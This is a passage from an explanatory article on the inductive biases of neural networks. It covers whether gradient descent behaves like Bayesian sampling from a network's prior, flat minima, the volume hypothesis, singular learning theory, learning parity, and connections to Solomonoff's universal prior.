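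*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks of each design, mostly for sequences of 20 bits. When the weights were large, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs' sensitivity was higher but still below 1/2. With the smaller weights that engineers normally use, the gap was smaller, and both designs had low sensitivity, with the transformers' somewhat lower.

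*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation. Attention takes a weighted average over all positions. If the parameters are bounded, each of N symbols has a weight of roughly 1/N, so flipping one bit of a long sequence changes the average very little. Layer normalisation can magnify this change because it divides by the spread of the values in a layer, which may be close to 0. But only a tiny share of parameter settings bring the spread close enough to 0.

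They proved that, with probability 1, a random transformer has sequences of every sufficiently large length on which no single flip changes the output. If the network is wide enough, the number of such sequences grows at least as fast as a fixed power of N. By comparison, a function drawn from the uniform prior has one such sequence on average, and has at least one with probability about 63%. In their experiments, the bias was much stronger than the theorem requires, and sensitivities clustered near 0 under all four methods they tried for drawing the parameters.

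Parity has no sequence of this kind, since every flip changes its output. "Copy the first bit" has none either, although only one flip in N affects it. The prior therefore gives probability 0 to computing either function correctly at every length while keeping the output a fixed distance from the borderline between 0 and 1. This result concerns very long sequences, and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers do learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. The theorem doesn't exclude "majority", which computes whether there are more 1s than 0s, because a single flip can change its output only when the two counts are nearly equal. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority has a positive probability under the prior.

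## Does training a network act like Bayesian updating?

A network's prior over functions describes it before training. Engineers then adjust its parameters, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. Whether the prior still matters afterwards depends on how closely two probabilities agree:

- The Bayesian posterior of a function f is the probability that a network with random parameters computes f, given that it fits the training data. Someone could sample from it by drawing networks at random and discarding every one that gets a training example wrong.
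- The optimiser's probability of f is the probability that training, started from random parameters, ends at f once the network fits the data.

Among the functions that fit, the posterior is just the prior rescaled:

posterior of f = P(f) / (total prior probability of all functions that fit)

The perceptron with two inputs shows that the two probabilities can differ. Suppose there is one training example, which requires an output of 1 when only the first input is on. The perceptron fits it whenever its first weight is positive, which leaves three possible functions:

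| Function | Posterior | Training stops at the first fit | Training continues for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Copy the first input" | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| "First but not second" | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The second input is off in the only example, so gradient descent never changes the second weight. If the first weight starts negative, training raises it to just above 0. At that point, a negative second weight outweighs it, and the perceptron computes "first but not second". If training continues, the first weight grows until it outweighs the second. The result of training therefore depends on the path and on when training stops, whereas the posterior depends only on the prior and the data.

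### Why the two might still agree

These three functions have similar prior probabilities, so the path matters a lot. But in larger networks, the probabilities of functions can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. If one function takes up 10²⁰ times as much of the parameter space as another, training would need an enormous bias toward the second to offset the difference. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares this with evolution, where RNA shapes that can be produced by many different genetic sequences tend to appear first.

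One version of gradient descent, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, does sample from a posterior. It adds random noise of a suitable strength to every step, and in the long run it visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. However, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that reaching these proportions takes unrealistically long. Ordinary SGD also has the wrong kind of noise for this sampling, because its noise is stronger in directions where the loss changes steeply. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that without any noise, training can stay stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the loss.

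### A direct comparison

Mingard and colleagues published the most detailed test so far in 2020 and 2021. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different starting points and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network.

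The two methods typically gave the most common functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The average error on the test images was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews and a small set of radar measurements, and for four other optimisers. They concluded that the prior, not SGD, is the main source of the network's inductive bias.

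The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. In the experiment, errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is approximately the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Two methods that tend to make errors on the same few images will therefore assign similar probabilities to whole functions. Also, the Gaussian process models an infinitely wide network, which may behave differently from the trained one.

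The match was much worse when 20% of the training labels were random. SGD's average error rose to 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. Random labels rule out the simplest functions. The remaining ones differ less in volume, so other features of training have more influence, as in the perceptron.

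### Flat minima

An older explanation of why networks generalise is based on the shape of the loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly increase the loss, and sharp if they increase it a lot. Many researchers have found that networks at flat minima do better on new data, and some think SGD tends to find flat minima.

A simple explanation is that when a function occupies a large volume of parameter space, small changes to the parameters usually leave it unchanged, so its minima tend to be flat. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) tested this on the seven-input Boolean network in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, those with higher prior probability were also flatter.

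But flatness can change without any change in the function. If a ReLU unit has a positive incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and the loss is (ab − 1)², then the settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same outputs for every input. The curvature in the direction of b is 2 in the first case and 200 in the second. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that some optimisers, including Adam, also weaken the link between flatness and accuracy, while the logarithm of P(f) still predicts accuracy well. They regard flatness as an imperfect local measure of volume.

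A standard bound connects P(f) to accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function that fits them all has an error rate of at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

For P(f) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.3%. Like the earlier bound for Occam's razor, it holds for any prior chosen in advance, so it is useful only if the network's prior suits the data.

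Gradient descent can also lead to flat minima for a reason unrelated to volume. If the curvature in some direction is h and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. When ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the network leaves the minimum. With a step size of 0.1, the network can't settle where the curvature exceeds 20. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer "Flatter" Solutions* describes research on how such instabilities favour flatter solutions. A Bayesian posterior has no step size, so this part of the bias comes from the optimiser.

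### Training by guessing

The "guess and check" method separates the prior from the optimiser more directly, because it doesn't use gradients. It draws random parameters until a network fits all the training data, which samples the posterior exactly. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way did about as well on new data as ones trained by SGD. They proposed the "volume hypothesis", that most parameter settings that fit the data also generalise well.

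*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced much of this result to a poor choice of starting weights. Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6% on new images and guessing reached 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network fitted the data, so SGD practically stopped there. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before. Running SGD on networks found by guessing also improved nearly all of them. In this experiment, the optimiser accounts for a large part of the bias.

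Guessing is practical only for very small datasets. A function drawn from the uniform prior fits 16 two-way labels with probability 1/65,536, and 32 labels with probability of about one in four billion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* used a method from physics to go further, with networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The method takes a random walk through the weights and keeps track of the training and test accuracy at each point. Each visit to a combination of accuracies makes a return to it less likely, until the walk visits all combinations about equally often. The size of the accumulated penalties then shows how much of the weight space each combination occupies. The walk gave these test accuracies for a typical random network that fits the data, compared with gradient descent on the same basic design:

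| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in accuracy shrinks as the data grow, which might explain why Mingard and colleagues found such close agreement with 10,000 images. But the ratio of errors rises on digits, where the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

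Other experiments with more data favour the random networks, so SGD can be better or worse than the posterior. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) estimated volumes by simulating the parameters as if they were moving particles. Networks typical of the largest low-loss regions generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD, especially among narrow ones. A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, examined networks that fit their training data long before they start to generalise, and found that gradient-based optimisers can trap them in minima that generalise badly.

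### What the theorems add

Two theoretical results show why there may be no single answer. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) studied large ReLU networks drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data, in cases where a much smaller network could also fit it. The large network can imitate the small one with a few of its units, as long as the weights leading into those units stay close to certain values. The other weights are free to vary. If the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000 units, this constrains roughly 100,000 weights out of about nine million. Networks that imitate the small one therefore take up a relatively large volume of the space of possible weights. Madhow and Wang prove that the error rate of a random fitting network is at most about the number of constrained weights divided by the number of examples, multiplied by factors that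 depend mainly on the small network's depth and on logarithms. A version of the result holds even if some training labels are wrong.

This bound becomes weaker as the large network gets wider. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that multiply several matrices together to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, where the true table has a simple structure called low rank. They proved that guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data as these networks get wider. In a linear network, this happens because the table's entries become independent of each other, by the central limit theorem, so the measurements carry no information about the rest of the table, much as under the uniform prior. Gradient descent from small starting weights is known to do well on this problem. Greater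 depth improves guess and check, which becomes perfect in linear networks with normalised weights as depth increases.

### Temperature

Tempering a posterior means raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A posterior with T below 1 is called "cold". In the example of the two emerald mines, one green stone gives the north mine a posterior of 3/4. At T = 1/2 the odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so the north mine's probability rises to 9/10.

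Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that cold posteriors predicted better than the true posterior for networks that classify images and text. If trained networks generalised because of Bayesian updating on their prior, the true posterior should do at least as well. But the prior or the likelihood might be wrong, so the result doesn't show that the optimiser supplies the missing bias. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a sampling method that needs much more computation and found that the advantage of cold posteriors mostly disappeared without data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images. Those copies are not independent observations, so an ordinary likelihood misrepresents how much evidence they provide.

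Under simplifying assumptions, SGD itself samples from a tempered posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives its temperature as proportional to

learning rate / (number of training examples × batch size).

According to this formula, making the batch four times as large should have the same effect as cutting the learning rate (the step size) to a quarter. Mingard and colleagues' measurements for the optimiser Adam fit this fairly well. The average error was 2.20% with batches of 128 images and 2.67% with batches of 512, but it fell to 2.14% when they used the larger batches with a learning rate four times as high. With a different loss function, however, larger batches improved accuracy.

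The choice of optimiser also shifted the probabilities. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. In these experiments such effects changed the error rate by about one or two percentage points, which is small compared with the 50% error of random guessing. Peleg and Hein's results with 16 images show that the optimiser can matter much more when data are scarce.

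### What networks learn first

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise irregular examples. In 2024 Nora Belrose and colleagues found that image classifiers first learn simple statistics, such as averages and correlations between pairs of pixels. Early in training, the networks could classify artificial images that matched real ones only in these statistics, but they later lost this ability.

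A linear model with squared error shows how such an order can arise. If the curvature in some direction is h and the training steps are small, the error in that direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−ht), where t is the training time. At t = 5, the error in a direction with curvature 1 has fallen to 0.7% of its original size, while the error in a direction with curvature 0.01 is still at 95%. Curvature is higher in directions where the inputs vary more, so the model learns the strongest patterns first. If training stops early, it will have barely learned the weak ones.

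A posterior for the complete data has no such sequence, so the order is a property of training. But the preference for simplicity need not come from gradient descent, because a posterior that starts at a very high temperature and cools gradually would also begin close to the prior, which favours simple functions, and add detail as the data gained influence.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(c) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss is at most c above it. For small c,

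V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ,

where λ is called the local learning coefficient. It has nothing to do with Carnap's λ.

Suppose that a network has two parameters, a and b. If the extra loss is a² + b², the region where it is at most c is a disc with area πc, so λ is 1. If b has no effect and the extra loss is a², the region is a strip with width 2√c, and λ is 1/2. The second minimum is more degenerate, meaning that the parameters can vary more without changing the function. After n examples, the posterior probability of the region near a minimum with average loss L is roughly proportional to

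e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).

With equal losses and 10,000 examples, the strip has about 100 times the posterior probability of the disc. If the disc's average loss were 0.001 lower, the first term would favour the disc by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would outweigh the strip's advantage. Posterior probability therefore concentrates where the loss is lowest and, among equally good minima, where the map from parameters to functions is most degenerate.

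*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) applies the theory to SGD. It models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, because degenerate regions are connected in complicated ways and some are hard to reach. It finds that, for reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach.

The favoured functions need not be simple. Suppose a designer builds a long, irregular list of outputs into a network and adds a switch, controlled by one parameter, that makes the network read from the list. When the switch is on, no other parameter has any effect. The function the network then computes is highly degenerate and takes up half of the parameter space, but it is as complex as the list. An explanation of why real networks prefer simple functions must also show that their designs make simple functions degenerate,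 which the theory's general theorems do not establish.

### Larger networks

For large networks, researchers can't count how often each function appears. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that sampling should concentrate on the neighbourhood of one trained network, because the whole posterior is too complicated to sample. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of such neighbourhoods by moving away from the trained parameters in many directions, measuring how far they could go before the outputs changed noticeably, and weighting the region by the distribution of starting parameters.

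For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the probability that a randomly drawn network would behave nearly the same way as 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The volume shrank during training, so the model's behaviour became more complex by this measure. They also trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, and deliberately taught one to do badly on some held-out images. Both fitted their training data well, but the one that generalised worse had a smaller estimated volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The true volumes may be far from these estimates.

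Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They find it more plausible that training selects between separate low-loss regions in proportion to their volume, but doesn't sample fairly within each region. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they measure the volume around a trained network rather than the probability that training will produce it. To estimate that probability, Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to the same behaviour.

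## When does a network's prior keep it from learning?

Suppose a learner with no inductive bias has to learn a Boolean function of seven inputs. It is given the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 input combinations, then picks at random among all the functions that fit them. Each of the other 64 outputs could be 0 or 1, so 2⁶⁴ functions fit, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

For any unseen setting, half of these functions output 1 and half output 0, because changing that one output turns each function into another that fits the training data equally well. The expected accuracy on unseen settings is therefore 50%, even though every function fits the training data perfectly. Only about 1 in 26,000 of the functions gets at least three quarters of the unseen settings right. More data would not help, because even with 127 known outputs the last one is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

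### Weakening the preference for simplicity

A network generalises only if its bias suits the data. Earlier studies suggested that networks generalise because they prefer simple functions, but those studies could not change this preference much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues could weaken this preference in their ten-layer tanh networks by increasing the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8.

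When the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, the network is in the ordered regime and its prior is close to that of a ReLU network. At 8 it is in the chaotic regime, where small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs often get different outputs. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, showed that the prior becomes uniform in the limit of infinite weights, width and depth, which would make the network the learner with no bias.

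For each target function, the researchers trained 1,000 networks, each on 64 of the 128 settings until it fitted them all, and then tested each network on the other 64. Networks with small starting weights made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with large ones, but both did badly on very complex targets. The small-weight networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the large-weight networks learned more complex ones. In another test, with 100 training settings and a simple target, 10,000 samples from the small-weight network included no function with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, while the large-weight network produced none below about 70.

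Large starting weights can also make gradient descent stop early, as in Peleg and Hein's experiment. To show that the prior was responsible, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training without using information about the optimiser.

The prediction combines the prior with what they call the error spectrum, which describes how closely functions of each complexity match the target. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all settings, it fits m independently drawn examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For m = 64, this is about 8% for a function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 settings, and about one in 100 million for one that is wrong on 32. (The exact values are lower, about 3% in the first case, because the 64 training settings are all different.) The predicted probability of learning a function with complexity K is then

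P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)ᵐ,

where P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K. The second factor is an average over the five functions at that complexity with the fewest errors. To find them, the researchers searched all of the roughly 276 million functions that differ from the target on at most five settings, and sampled others.

The predictions captured the main differences between the two kinds of network across several targets and amounts of training data. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. These results are good evidence that the prior caused most of the difference in accuracy. But the formula is a rough approximation, and it predicts only the learned function's complexity, not the function itself.

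Larger starting weights also reduced accuracy in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs. The advantage of small starting weights shrank when the researchers randomised 25% or 50% of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex.

### Why a mild preference is not enough

Even the large-weight network strongly favours individual simple functions, but complex functions are so numerous that it usually computes one of them.

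A simplified calculation shows how strong the preference has to be. Suppose that about 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, for K up to 128 bits, and that the target has a complexity of 30 bits. A function unrelated to the target fits m examples by chance with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so about 2¹²⁸⁻ᵐ of the most complex functions fit. The table compares their total weight with the target's, before rescaling:

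| Prior weight of each function | Target | 128-bit functions that fit 64 examples | 128-bit functions that fit 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 2^(−K/2) | 2⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 2⁻³⁶ |
| Equal for all | 1 | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁸ |

With 64 examples and the first prior, the target outweighs the complex functions by a factor of 17 billion. With the second prior, the complex functions together outweigh the target by a factor of 33,000, although each individually has far less weight than the target. With 100 examples, the target outweighs them under the second prior too. This agrees with the experiments, in which extra data helped the large-weight networks more than the small-weight ones.

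The first prior can also keep a network from learning, because the network needs at least about as many examples as the target has bits. At each complexity, the functions that fit 64 examples by chance have a total weight of about 2⁻⁶⁴, which is more than the weight of a target much above 60 bits.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Mingard, 2025), claims to prove that efficient learning requires a prior in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The first prior in the table roughly has this form, because about 2ᴷ functions are at least as simple as one with complexity K. According to the thesis, a weaker preference for simplicity leaves some error, while a stronger one makes many functions too hard to learn.

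The no-free-lunch theorem still holds, so success on simple targets lowers average accuracy on the others, but the drop can be tiny. Fewer than one in 100 million seven-input functions have a complexity of 100 bits or less, so perfect accuracy on all of them would lower the average on the rest by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

### Labels with nothing to learn

Networks can also fit data that contain no pattern. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. According to Mingard and colleagues, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images whether the labels were correct or random. A network that has memorised random labels should get about 10% of new images right, which is chance. So a network's ability to express a function that fits the training data doesn't explain why it generalises when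 the labels are correct.

No prior could have done better on the random labels. Consider 1,000 images with two possible labels each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and their probabilities sum to 1, so under any prior a random labelling has an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Write P(S) for the probability that a network with random parameters fits m training labels. A standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, functions drawn from the posterior have an average error of at most

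1 − exp(−[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)).

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 5.5% if P(S) is 10⁻²⁰. If P(S) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. The failure on random labels comes from the data, since the training labels carry no information about the labels of new examples.

### Short descriptions that networks find hard

Parity has a short description: output 1 if the number of 1s is even. If its outputs are listed in numerical order of the inputs, the second half of the list is the first half with 0 and 1 exchanged. But parity also has the highest possible sensitivity.

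Mingard and colleagues trained small-weight networks on parity with five inputs, using 16 of the 32 possible input settings. The networks fitted all 16 but did worse than chance on the others. Each unseen setting has five neighbours that differ from it in one input, and all five have the opposite output. Two or three of these neighbours are usually in the training data, so a prior that favours similar outputs for similar inputs favours the wrong output, much as the grue prior did for emeralds. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 settings, the networks did learn parity, so enough data can overcome this bias.

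A related function outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. Its outputs repeat the pattern 1001, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low, but a network with five inputs never produced it in 100 million random draws of its parameters. The trained network didn't generalise well on it either.

With many inputs, parity is also hard for a different reason. Suppose that the target is the parity of some unknown subset of n inputs, which allows 2ⁿ possible targets. Write the outputs as +1 and −1, and let N(x) be the network's output. With squared error, the only part of the gradient for a parameter w that depends on the target f is proportional to

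the average over inputs of f(x) × ∂N(x)/∂w.

This measures how well f correlates with one function, the derivative of N. The 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of their correlations with any one function sum to at most 1, and the average square is at most 1/2ⁿ. For seven inputs, a typical correlation is at most about 9%. For 40 inputs it is about one in a million, so the gradient gives almost no information about which inputs matter, and the training program would need roughly a trillion examples to distinguish the correlation from random variation.

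This is a failure of the search, because a suitable function exists and the data identify it. Each example gives one equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a few more than 40 examples are usually enough to solve for the subset. In the five-input experiment, gradient descent fitted the data easily but found the wrong functions. Low training loss with high test error suggests a problem with the prior, or with a bias that the optimiser adds. If the training loss stays high even though the network can express a function that fits, the search has failed.

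### Features that cannot adapt

A network's features are the values that its hidden layers compute from the input. Ordinary training changes these features to suit the task, but they stay fixed in the infinite-width limit that leads to a Gaussian process. In that limit, the random starting parameters set the correlations between a layer's values for different inputs, and training changes only how the last layer combines the features.

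This need not do harm. Mingard and colleagues approximated the limit with a network that had 16,384 units per layer, and trained only its last layer on seven-input functions. They used three targets of different complexity and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 settings. The learned functions closely matched, in complexity, those learned by a much smaller network with all its layers trained.

Fixed features can seriously limit learning when only a few of many inputs matter. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and the target indicates whether two particular ones are equal. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and the corresponding functions are uncorrelated. After m examples, a Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum of m fixed functions, one for each example. On average over the pairs, such sums can account for at most m/499,500 of the target's variation, which is 2% with 10,000 examples. Yet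 30 random examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong pair.

This limit applies even to an exact calculation of the posterior, so better optimisation would not remove it. A network of finite width can avoid it by adjusting its first layer to respond to the two inputs that matter. Mingard and colleagues think that feature learning probably explains much of why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

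### Simple cues that mislead

Sometimes two patterns fit the training data equally well, and the designer wants the network to learn the less simple one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images that each paired a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, either half of the image was enough to determine the label. In one test set only the digit predicted the label, and in another only the photograph did. Ordinary ReLU networks relied on the digit, and when only the photograph predicted the label, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

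More training images of the same kind would not solve the problem. The hypothesis that the digit determines the label and the hypothesis that the photograph does predict every training label equally well, so by Bayes's theorem the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. Only images whose digit and photograph indicate different labels can change that ratio.

Teney and colleagues shifted the networks' preference away from the digits by replacing ReLU with other operations, which they chose using images where only one half was informative. This improved accuracy on the photographs, but not to the level of a network trained on photographs without misleading digits. With enough further training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the outcome depended on the length of training as well as the design.

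*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes distrusting simple solutions, the opposite of the usual preference. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a very simple solution is probably a shortcut that works only on data like the training set. The paper suggests detecting such shortcuts with a small network, which can learn only simple patterns. This is reasonable for hard problems, but someone has to know beforehand that the problem is hard, and the training labels don't indicate that.

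### Does one strength of bias suit every task?

Teney and colleagues also looked for the best bias on more than 20 datasets. They had a program design an operation as a curve through about 50 adjustable points, instead of choosing one such as ReLU in advance. The program repeatedly trained a new network with the current curve, then changed the curve to improve accuracy on held-out examples.

The new operations helped very little with classifying images. When the program started from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth version almost identical to GeLU, which engineers already use widely. The new operations clearly improved accuracy when the networks had to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity, for example by outputting a value near 7 for an image of a 7. The more accurate networks on this task computed more complex functions.

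Results were mixed on tables of data with columns such as dates and categories, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time. Networks with the new operations closed the gap. ReLU did well on some datasets, where the best networks computed simple functions, but on others the best functions were much more complex.

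The largest improvements were on 22 arithmetic and similar tasks. One task was to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 27, and the new operation reached high test accuracy on it about ten times as fast as ReLU. A single operation designed for all 22 tasks had an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Operations designed for one task each averaged 54.0% across all 22.

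These experiments used small networks, and a new operation can make training easier as well as change the prior, so some of the tenfold gain in speed may come from easier training. Accuracy also depends on more than the strength of the simplicity bias. On photographs of house numbers, networks with different operations had different accuracies even when their functions were equally complex.

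## Do neural networks approximate the universal prior?

Many networks favour functions that compress well, and the universal prior favours sequences with short programs. Some researchers therefore describe deep learning as a practical approximation to Solomonoff's theory. Their claim comes in three versions:

- Networks prefer functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. The main evidence comes from Boolean functions, with Lempel-Ziv compression standing in for the true complexity.
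- Training is a search for short programs that explain the data. The evidence comes from trained networks in which researchers have found recognisable algorithms.
- Averaging over a network's parameters, as a Bayesian would, works almost as well as averaging over all programs that run within some limit on time and memory. The support for this version consists of theorems and a conjecture that nobody has proved.

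### Algorithms inside trained networks

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these and did badly on the rest, but after much more training it began to answer those correctly too.

The researchers worked out the method from the parameters. The network represents each number n as an angle, 2πkn/113, for a few different whole numbers k. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles into those of their sum, using standard identities. It then gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score that depends on

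cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the values of k.

Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as high. With k = 40 it scores −0.61, so a few values of k together separate the right answer from the others.

A table of memorised answers fits the training pairs as well as this method, so something besides the data must favour the method. One candidate is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the parameters slightly after every training step. Musat notes that weight decay alone can make a network generalise after it has memorised its training data.

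In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found a similar structure in an image classifier. Its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which combine detectors for simpler shapes. The detectors for many objects use the same edge detectors, much as different parts of a program use the same subroutine.

These cases show that gradient descent can find algorithms, but not that it usually does or that the algorithms it finds are the shortest. Researchers have understood very few networks this completely. Parity on 40 inputs has a short program, but gradient descent can't find it in practice.

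Program length may also be the wrong measure for an ordinary network. A short program can find the best move in a chess position by trying every continuation, but it would take far too long to run. A network with ten layers performs only ten rounds of calculation. Its natural counterpart is a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates, which also performs a limited number of operations. Musat describes a 2025 theorem by Arthur Jacot that gives upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function, in terms of the smallest weights with which a residual network can approximate the same function.

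### Averaging over programs and over weights

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory. The learner in its proof sees a series of inputs and predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each before seeing the correct label. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all programs of exactly T bits.

Unlike the uniform prior over sequences, this prior favours simple predictors. *From SLT to AIT* explains this by counting the ways to pad a short program. Suppose T is 1,000 and the shortest program for some predictor has 100 bits. The other 900 bits can be anything, so at least 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs make the same predictions, and the predictor has a prior probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

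Bushnaq makes the learner computable by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps and limiting its memory. By the usual domination argument, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of any program within these limits by at most the program's length in bits.

He then replaces programs with parameter settings and gives the learner a uniform prior over a large box of them. Take any setting w*. Let v be the share of the box in which the network's log probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w*, for both labels and on every possible input. After N labels,

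expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w* + log₂(1/v) + Nε.

The proof drops every setting outside this share from the average, which can only raise the loss. Each remaining setting loses at most ε bits more per label than w* does.

If v is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 5,100 bits more than w* over 100,000 labels, or about 0.05 bits per label. Over 1,000 labels, the bound is about 5 bits per label, which is too loose to be useful.

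Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M gives a rough idea of the penalty in a real network. It corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 0.012 bits per word when spread over 100 billion words of text. The penalty in this bound would be higher, because their estimate doesn't require the outputs to match on every possible input.

Unlike the main theorems of singular learning theory, Bushnaq's bound doesn't assume that all the examples come independently from one distribution, so it also applies to a classifier that learns from outdoor photographs and is then given indoor ones. But the proof assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels after the change. The bound also limits only the total loss, so all 5,000 bits of extra loss could fall on the indoor photographs.

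A more basic limitation is that the bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, because it follows from domination and does not depend on simplicity. To connect networks with programs, one must also show that predictors with short programs take up a large share of the parameter space.

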